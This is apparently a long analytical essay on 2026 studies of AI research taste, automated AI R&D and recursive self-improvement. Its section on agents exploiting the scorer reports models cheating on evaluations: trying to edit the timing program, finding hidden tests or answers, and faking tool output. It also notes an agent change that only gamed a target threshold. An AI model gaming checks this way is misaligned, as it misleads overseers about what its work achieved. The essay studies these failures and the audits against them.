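People can make those judgements instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes of individual work and four minutes of discussion for each proposal.

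Before discussing the proposals, two researchers preferred the same one in a pair only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for researchers who had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence, and stayed near chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferences in these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

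Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41 and 60 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. The test used 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models guessed at random and independently, the best would typically score about 60 per cent too.

Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it was given longer to think. It also got 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, far worse than guessing.

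In those 18 pairs, both proposals responded to the same research question. Models tended to favour the one that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. The low score is therefore partly due to models following prompts too closely, which would be easier to correct than bad judgement.

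Disagreement among the researchers can't explain the rest of the gap. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with the same probability p and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77,

which gives p = 0.87. A perfect judge would then score 87 per cent on the test, and a model that identified the better proposal 64 per cent of the time would score 60. Noisy labels pull scores towards 50 per cent, but not by enough to hide a model with excellent taste. This assumes that the researchers' mistakes are independent, and it fails if they share the same misconceptions.

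Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 already does fairly well on pairs from different research questions.

### Agreeing with what the field did next

Ten minutes per proposal is very little compared with the months researchers spend on their own projects. *IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with the projects that researchers committed that longer time to. Agents based on six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, and another model compared these with more than 11,000 papers from 2026.

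The comparison divides every idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The score is the share of parts in human papers that a similar proposal matches, with more weight given to parts that papers rarely share. The reference level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, which is only 11 to 14 per cent because researchers mostly try to do something new. The models' proposals scored roughly 2 per cent, about 18 per cent of that level.

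The human researchers had an advantage because they could react to what happened during 2026. If a new model in February made a method attractive, dozens of papers might adopt it, and an agent limited to the literature of 2025 could not have known. But two of the six models finished training before 2026, and they matched more human ideas than the newer models, some of which may have been trained on 2026 papers. This suggests that missing information was not the main problem.

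A low match might also mean that the models had good ideas that people overlooked. To test this, the study had experts review proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews. The models' proposals were closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. This counts against the models being ahead of the field, though reviewers who share the field's habits might undervalue unusual ideas.

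### Ideas that look better than they turn out

Reviewers can also overrate ideas. Si and colleagues had experts compare research ideas from a language model with ideas from human researchers, without telling them which were which. Kanke recounts that the experts rated the model's ideas as more novel, but that the model's advantage disappeared when researchers later carried out ideas from both groups. *IdeaTaste* says the advantage narrowed. The ideas had not changed, so the experts must have first rated the model's ideas highly for something that the experiments didn't bear out.

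In a hypothetical example, one proposal suggests having a model argue with three copies of itself before it answers a question. It reads well, nobody has published it, and it gets a higher rating than a duller proposal to remove bad examples from the training data. When both are tested, the second method works, but the first uses four times as much compute for no gain because the copies make the same mistakes as the original.

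This makes a score on TASTE hard to interpret. When a model and the experts prefer different proposals, the model may have worse taste, or the experts may have been impressed by the more attractive idea. The only way to find out is to carry out both proposals. Researchers in the study that Wen and colleagues drew on needed 103 hours for each proposal. At that rate, the 50 proposals in TASTE would take more than 5,000 hours. Agents could now do much of that work, as they did for Kanke.

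The objection is weaker for tests that use real results. The winners in the pairs collected by Wen and by Mule don't depend on anyone's opinion, although the pairs still leave out ideas that failed so badly that nobody published them. Foster and colleagues avoid that problem too, because their agents had to work with the results of their own choices.

### Training a model to have taste

The rise from 52 to 77 per cent in Wen and colleagues' test shows that training can improve predictions about which method wins. Training can teach a broader sense of what is worth doing only if researchers find a signal to train on. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations, the number of times other papers refer to a paper.

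The training data consist of 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same field and year, but one has many more citations. A model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and is rewarded if it picks the more cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 70 to 83 per cent, about the same as that of the much larger GPT-5.4. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the trained model's accuracy was 83 per cent, up from 72 per cent before training.

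Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to train another model to propose ideas. That model reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The trained model's ideas had higher predicted impact than the untrained model's.

These results show that a model can learn what tends to get cited, which is partly a matter of fashion. If half a field moves to a new topic next year, any competent paper on that topic will collect citations, and a model can predict those citations by recognising the topic. Tong and colleagues describe a case in which the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Part of its reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer than methods of producing data, which is a judgement about the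 topics rather than whether either method works.

Predicting citations seems to get much harder when all the papers share a topic. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at ranking 38 papers, all on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, by how quickly they gathered citations. The comparison is imperfect because those models had no special training and the papers' citation counts may have been closer together. But the result is what one would expect if much of the skill lies in spotting popular topics.

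A company trying to improve its models needs ideas that work, whether or not anyone cites them. Records of experiments are therefore a better training signal than citations, and companies produce more of them every day. But a company has no results for the experiments it decided not to run. A model trained on these records could learn which of the company's usual ideas succeed but nothing about the ideas its researchers never considered.

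### Why the scores barely follow capability

On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the leading models rose eightfold in nine months. None of the cheaper tests shows anything similar, and they disagree about whether more capable models do better at all:

| Test | How the score varies with the model |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Untrained models are all close to 50 per cent. The same training adds 25 points for GPT-4.1 but only 9 for the older GPT-3.5. |
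| Tong and colleagues | After training, related models rise from 62 per cent at the smallest size to 82 at the largest. |
| Wang and colleagues | Without records, 13 models range from −0.36 to 0.62. With records, they range from 0.64 to 0.90. |
| Kanke | Four larger models propose about three worthwhile experiments in five, and two smaller ones about one in five. |
| Baig and colleagues | There is no clear trend, and several of the strongest models are near chance. |
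| *IdeaTaste* | The models trained before 2026 match human ideas better than the newer ones. |

Foster and colleagues used a single language model in their main experiment, so it can't show a trend.

More capable models mostly do better when results determine the correct answer or when they can learn from many examples. They do not do consistently better in the two tests that compare models without task-specific training with people's preferences or plans. Models may be getting better at finding what works without coming to share researchers' opinions about it, but the opinion-based tests are also the least able to detect improvement. TASTE has too few pairs to distinguish a score of 60 per cent from one of 65, and several of the models in *IdeaTaste* are small, cheap ones whose results are weak evidence about the most capable models.

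Accuracy percentages can also understate useful progress. Suppose a model has to find the best of 16 ideas in a knockout tournament, and it picks the better idea in each comparison with the same probability. The best idea has to win four rounds, which happens 13 per cent of the time if the model is 60 per cent accurate and 41 per cent of the time if it is 80 per cent accurate. Increasing accuracy by a third therefore roughly triples the chance of finding the best idea.

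That helps only if accuracy rises, and even in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests the models' predictions improved slowly while their multipliers rose sharply. The more likely explanation is that TasteVal rewards learning from results, which the cheaper tests mostly leave out. A model in TasteVal gets a result every few hours and can correct a bad guess with the next experiment, whereas a model judging a proposal gets one attempt and no feedback. Wang and colleagues' findings fit this well. Raising their model's thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its ranking of experiments from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past results at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

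If that is right, the recent gains will help companies most on problems where experiments are small and quick. They will help less when a company has to commit months of computing to one large training run, because it needs good judgement before the results come in.

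## Testing models on tasks of improving AI systems

An agent can easily get quick feedback when its task is to improve a piece of AI software. It starts with a working program and a way to score it. It proposes a change, runs the changed program and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise it returns to the best version so far and tries something else. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, describes this loop in ten recent systems. They differ mainly in what the agent may change, what evaluates the result and how they select which changes to keep.

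Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released a small version called autoresearch in 2026, which shows how little the loop needs. The agent may edit only one file, which trains a small language model for five minutes, and the score is the model's error on unseen text. Out of roughly 700 attempts, 20 changes were kept. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, an average of about 0.6 per cent each. On a single chip, 700 five-minute runs take 58 hours and would cost about $146 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn paid, excluding the cost of running the agent.

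More than 97 per cent of the agent's attempts failed, so it needed a reliable score and experiments that used little compute, rather than good research taste. The human baseline is also rather imprecise. The agent started from training code that Karpathy, an expert, had already worked on, but the figures don't show what he would have found in another 58 hours.

### What agents have improved so far

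Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) worked on chip-level code and sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened overall training time by 1 per cent. These two figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. But 1 per cent of a frontier training run is a lot of computing, and the gain was in a production system, which is unusual among these studies.

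Other agents rewrite the code around a model, often called a harness, which gives the model its tools and manages what it reads. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, describes an agent that edits its own harness. Its score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, similarly edits its own harness, and its score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch off from any of them, so a change that seems useless at first can still contribute to a later improvement.

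Neither system changed the weights of its language model. Both harnesses started out very basic, so part of the gain probably came from adding tools that any engineer would have added. Weco's AIDE², announced in July 2026, used a baseline that was harder to beat. According to AI Engineer, an outer loop rewrites an inner research agent and selects improvements under a fixed testing budget. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days the resulting agent beat a harness that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

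Agents can also change a model's weights by choosing how to train it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault came with a way to measure it, so the task was much more like autoresearch than most safety research is.

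The results were worse on PostTrainBench, a broader task in which agents must turn a raw language model into a useful one. On average, even the best agent fell far short of what the companies' own engineers had achieved with the same models. But it beat them on one part of the benchmark where the goal was narrow and the score was clear.

### From 650 attempts to half a per cent

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a much better human baseline. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. AI agents are credited on four of the first 77 records, each time with a human co-author. One of those agents noticed that the program was ignoring one of its settings, an error people had missed for months.

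In 2026, METR had six models try to beat the record of 85.56 seconds from March. Each agent could use 32 chips at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the money went on experiments, and the rest paid for running the agent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. Its final program relied mainly on five changes, which METR showed to the person who maintains the speedrun:

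| Change | Apparent gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the output layer's recent weights before the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| Load the training text more efficiently | 0.4% | Good |
| Stop adjusting some small parameters near the end | 0.1–0.2% | Acceptable, but less general |
| Train for slightly longer at the final setting | 0.1% | Acceptable, but less general |
| Stop adjusting some large layers just before the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |

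The five gains add up to about 1.6 per cent. When METR reran the program many times, it measured a real gain of about 1 per cent, and only around half of that came from changes the maintainer would accept. So 650 variants yielded four usable changes and a speed-up of roughly half a per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent, 60 per cent of which came from acceptable changes.

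The rejected change shows how an agent can meet a target without finding anything useful. Freezing parts of a network late in training is a reasonable idea, but GPT-5.5's version froze them only once the error was within about 0.001 of the level the run had to reach. Most people who train models aren't training to a fixed error level, so they couldn't use this rule.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, also appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy results will almost always appear to make progress, even if none of its changes help. Suppose it tries 700 changes that do nothing, and the measured time varies by 0.3 per cent from run to run. The best of the 700 will typically look about 0.9 per cent faster.

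The speedrun agents found much smaller gains than the 11 per cent that autoresearch found, even though METR used newer models than GPT-5 in four of its six runs. The most likely reason is that dozens of people had already spent two years on the speedrun. A percentage gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much work went into the starting point.

### How much a person would have cost

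METR also estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took people 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500. It based this on a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record and on reports from two leading contributors, who said they had spent 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8 per cent.

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. With $10,000, a person working at METR's estimated rate would gain 4 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

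These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle estimate probably understates the cost of the human work, because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent reading, thinking and talking between records, and all the effort behind the published papers they borrowed from. METR's setup also encouraged the agents to waste money on chips, though METR thinks they would not have got much further with a setup that encouraged them to spend less.

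METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents at the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

One explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. If so, a company can't double its progress by doubling the number of agents, but a better model that finds improvements that are harder to find could add a lot at once. Measured horizons would also shrink on any problem other agents have already worked on, without the models getting worse.

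The speedrun also offers some evidence on how fast ideas get harder to find. The human effort behind each 1 per cent gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That puts β near zero in Jones's equation, in which case even weak help from AI could make progress accelerate. I would treat this as a curiosity for now, because the effort figures come mostly from a model reading other people's code and only weakly matched the contributors' own accounts. METR itself doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range.

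### When agents exploit the scorer

METR had to redesign its version of the speedrun because agents in early trials tried to cheat. In the final version, the agents could not edit the program that timed each run and calculated the error. That program also checked that each model started untrained.

Cheating is a common problem in these tests. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In some attempts, the model uncovered hidden tests or answers.

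Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its score is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 45 per cent if it counts as failure, and 53 per cent if the evaluator drops those 15 tasks. None of these scores is clearly right, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted.

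Cheating can distort the trend across models as well as individual scores. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in several 2026 benchmarks, stronger models exploited the scoring more often and less obviously. Better models would then appear to improve AI faster partly because they were better at cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated, for example by faking the output of its tools, but its developers kept the final checks outside the loop, where the agent could not reach them.

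A company's research has the same weakness. Any score an agent can influence will eventually reward the wrong thing, and the resulting change may enter the next model. People or other models then have to audit the changes, which takes up some of the time the agents saved.

### Where models stand now

METR ran its speedrun experiment in the first half of 2026, and models have improved since. It now uses a cheaper variant called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, one of five tasks in METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 at work whose results are easy to check, mainly because of strong results on that task. The judgement also drew on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to edit the published summary. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D.

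*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and concludes that public models are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the latest time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are for tasks with checkable answers, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

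Time horizons were already hard to measure in March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test, and few long tasks were left to show where it would fail. For many of those long tasks, nobody had measured how long they take a human, so the times were guesses.

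METR has since added much longer tasks, but paying several experts to spend a month on each one is expensive. A model also needs a large budget to attempt them, so its score depends partly on how much the evaluator spends.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend.

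If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. This error would not cancel out, and it would mean horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time across that range does not mean models were improving at a steady rate.

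Despite all this, the evidence supports the premise's third claim, that better models do better on tasks of improving AI, as long as there is a score to raise. On the speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, while the other four models, including the more recent GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found some. But companies trained the newer models with more compute and more human work, so these comparisons don't show that one round of AI-made improvements makes the next round easier.

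### Is the improved system a better improver?

Testing whether an agent that has improved itself is also better at improving AI systems requires holding the language model fixed. Suppose an agent called Old rewrites its own harness to produce New, and both run on the same model. Each gets the same budget to improve a copy of a third agent, which solves 20 of 100 tasks. If Old raises the score to 26 and New raises it to 30, New is better at improving agents. If both reach 26, New may still be much better at ordinary tasks, but that advantage doesn't speed up further self-improvement.

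An improver that never gets better at improving can still raise a score repeatedly, so a rising score does not show that improvements compound. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* gives the hope of compounding as one reason to let the agent edit itself, because a better programmer should write better changes to its own code. That is plausible, but the rise from 17 to 53 per cent would look much the same if each round had simply added another useful tool.

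"Darwin Gödel Machine" comes close to testing whether improved agents are better at making further improvements. In the main experiment, each improved agent wrote the next change to its own code. In a control experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes, whichever version they applied to. The language model stayed the same. The control made less progress, which suggests that the improved agents were better at this task. This is encouraging evidence for the feedback loop, but such experiments are too expensive to repeat many times, and one lucky early change can affect everything that follows.

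Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the agents with the best benchmark scores are not always the best to build on. They therefore rate an agent by the scores of its descendants. In an invented example, agent X solves 50 per cent of tasks but its descendants average 48, while agent Y solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 56. A loop that selects by agents' own scores would build on X rather than Y.

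This is some evidence against the premise that being a better model is nearly the same as being a better improver, but it doesn't fully separate the two. Y's descendants might do well because Y is good at editing code, or because Y's code happens to be easy to extend. X might also have little left to fix. Having X and Y both improve the same third agent would distinguish these explanations.

AIDE² comes closer than most systems to the self-improvement people worry about, because it improves a research agent. The resulting agent outperformed the hand-tuned harness, which is evidence that the loop produced a better researcher. To test whether the new agent is also better at producing its own successor, researchers would need to put it in charge of the outer loop and compare it with the old agent in that role.

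Even a clear success would not show self-sustaining acceleration. For example, an improver that stays the same might gain 10 points in the first round, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, while one that learns from each round might gain 10, 8 and 6.4. The second improver's gains still shrink each round, even though it is getting better at making improvements.

With a fixed language model, the loop will almost certainly slow down eventually, since a harness can only help a model use the abilities it has. HarnessX, another system that rewrites harnesses, produced its largest gains on the weakest models, perhaps because strong models can work around a bad harness. A fair test of the whole feedback loop would also have to include changes to the weights. A company would train two successors with the same chips and staff, one with help from the old model and one with help from the new. Companies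 are unlikely to do this at frontier scale, because they would have to pay for an extra training run to answer a scientific question.

### Whether small gains survive at full size

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Some discoveries carry over to larger models. Muon, a training procedure invented by people, began as a speedrun record and later helped to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. There is less evidence that agents' own discoveries carry over. The autoresearch changes still helped on a model twice as deep, but that model is still much smaller than frontier models.

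Other gains could disappear in larger models. GPT-5.5 saved 0.4 per cent by loading text more efficiently, which helps when each training step takes a fraction of a second and the chips sometimes wait for data. In a much larger model, each step takes longer, so the next batch of text has time to arrive while the chips are still busy. The saving could be close to zero, even though the change is sound. The speedrun's maintainer also thought that much of the agents' work, which was mostly adjusting settings, would be less useful for other models.

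Changes to a harness seem to transfer better between models. Researchers developed a harness called LIFE-HARNESS on a model with 4 billion parameters, and it improved 17 other models without further training. Many of an agent's failures come from badly formed commands or cluttered records of its work, and fixing those helps almost any model. But such fixes make models more useful without reducing the compute needed to train them, so they raise algorithmic efficiency only indirectly, by making research agents more productive.

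Gains on a test can also fail to carry over to real work at the same size. In one project at Anthropic, an automated research system closed most of the gap on a benchmark, but its method did not help in production. HarnessX and a related system, SIA, both reported large improvements, but only on the tasks used to develop them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

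A company can deal with some of this by testing in stages. Suppose agents run 10,000 small experiments and find 200 changes that seem to help. The company tries those on a model ten times larger, where 40 still help. The first stage is cheap and needs little judgement. But on a model a hundred times larger, each experiment may cost so much that the company can afford to test only 10 of the 40, so someone has to predict which are most likely to still help at that size.

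## Testing models on research with no score to climb

An agent with a reliable score can manage with little research taste, because it can use the score to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. This works even on very large jobs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software projects that would take people months or years. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links such gains to training that rewards models for reaching answers a computer can check. Salvaggio argues that skill at these tasks need not carry over to research that no computer can grade.

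When research has no score, someone has to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer, and recognise when an approach has failed. Models got about half as much out of their compute on TasteVal when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, but those tasks still had a single number to aim for, which much research lacks.

### Letting a paper's authors grade the agent

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent is given the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same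 papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated.

The study, published in August 2026, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. If new patients differ from earlier ones, its accuracy may drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes in harmless ways, without knowing the right answers for the new patients.

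Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs, plus chips for experiments and full web access. The authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

In the personality paper, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful". It trained models on text typical of each trait and measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait, which the reviewer called potentially circular. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer compared this to a "proof by example". The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that closely resembled published methods. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

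The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the authors had started with.

When those hypotheses produced bad results, the agents dropped individual ideas too early but stayed with the overall project too long. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of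 their $3,000 unspent.

### Whether a model's review could serve as a score

The reviewing copy raised many of the same objections as the human experts, which suggests that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a company could train models on such reviews and make open-ended research more like a scored task. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The copy was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

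*Into the Unknown* (2026) tests another way to produce a score. Its developers write a checklist for each research problem before scientists see the AI-written papers, then compare it with the scientists' criticisms. Depending on the question, the checklists covered 89 to 100 per cent of the criticisms on average, but assessments based on them matched the scientists' in 69 to 100 per cent of cases. Apparently, a checklist can include the right issues and still lead to a wrong judgement about whether a paper deals with them properly.

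People supply the question in shadow evaluations, but *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had agents choose their own. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the five papers the agents produced. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. This resembles Kanke's finding that agents mostly propose sound but safe experiments. A weakness of both studies is that models did the judging.

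### How much two rejections prove

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias probably doesn't explain the main faults, though, since anyone can check that a few failed signals don't rule out all others.

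The set-up may have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed. More time would probably not have helped much, because they left so much of the budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures. Unlike the earlier agents, this one spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to develop the best one.

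The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but companies have since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5 got almost three times as much out of its compute on TasteVal as Opus 4.8 did, so it might not have rejected six approaches on such weak evidence. However, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff, even though the model had already passed the expert baseline on TasteVal. The two rejections are therefore good evidence about models from the first half of 2026 but weak evidence about those available in December.

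### Why easy improvements can run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how agents can find real improvements without being able to replace researchers. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, slowly, while an agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower ones. Write λ for the share of apples within the agent's reach, x for spending on human (H) or agent (A) effort, and r for how quickly that effort finds apples. Then

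share of apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H).

The agent's spending appears only in the first term, so no amount of it can pick the high apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low. Each week, an agent picks half of the low apples that remain, and a person picks a tenth of all the apples that remain. If each starts with a full tree, the totals are:

| Weeks of work | Picked by the agent | Picked by the person |
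|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 34 |
| 5 | 39 | 41 |
| 10 | 40 | 65 |
| 20 | 40 | 88 |

The agent is far ahead at first, but the person overtakes it in the fifth week. If the agent clears the low apples and the person then takes over, the person still picks a tenth of what remains each week. The agent's work gives the person a head start of about five weeks, which never grows. In economic models where AI multiplies researchers' output, by contrast, the increase in speed lasts.

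The NanoGPT speedrun contains both kinds of improvement. Muon, which people invented, cut training time by 21 per cent. Of the changes credited to AI, one saved about 1.2 per cent by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another saved about 0.9 per cent by merging two operations on the chip. Cunningham and Shetty expect low apples to be common in parts of AI development where tests need few resources, such as improving a harness, and scarcer in large training runs.

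A better AI model can reach higher apples, meaning improvements that are harder to find, so each release can bring another burst of gains. Whether the bursts grow depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach. If each apple picked lets the next model reach one centimetre higher, the bursts grow without human help only while each new centimetre holds more than one apple. Nobody has measured how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their model a proof of concept. Their basic version also leaves out the possibility that a human discovery adds low apples, as when a new architecture comes with dozens of untuned settings.

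### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects AI to become central to AI development without making progress take off. He gives three reasons in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026.

One is that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a model's error on a test set, but a model with less error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers improve many things at once and make the improvements work together. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

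Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, because copies of the same model tend to suggest similar solutions and someone has to direct the agents. A researcher may do well with three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. The remaining obstacle, which he considers fairly small, is organisational. Companies won't give agents billions of dollars' worth of compute without people deciding which projects get it.

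These frictions are plausible, and the shadow evaluations, which came later, fit the first of them well. But Lambert doesn't estimate how large they are, and he needs to in order to conclude that progress will look more linear than exponential, because a process can lose a lot at each step and still accelerate if the gains are large enough. The limit of 300 tasks would also matter less if models learned to set tasks for one another. He expects them to run into the same problem, which is likely if they can't select problems well, but no one has shown that this weakness will last.

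In *Where I stand on RSI*, published in September, Lambert (2026) repeated the argument but conceded that designing and testing experiments could soon become ten times faster. He did not extend this to forming hypotheses or building intuition. He would change his forecast if AI made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination.

### How much novelty progress needs

Most human research doesn't meet that standard either. In TasteVal, neither models nor experts submitted an invention. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) argues that the field rarely depends on radical ideas such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers mostly make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. Clark concludes that even uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than AI with original ideas.

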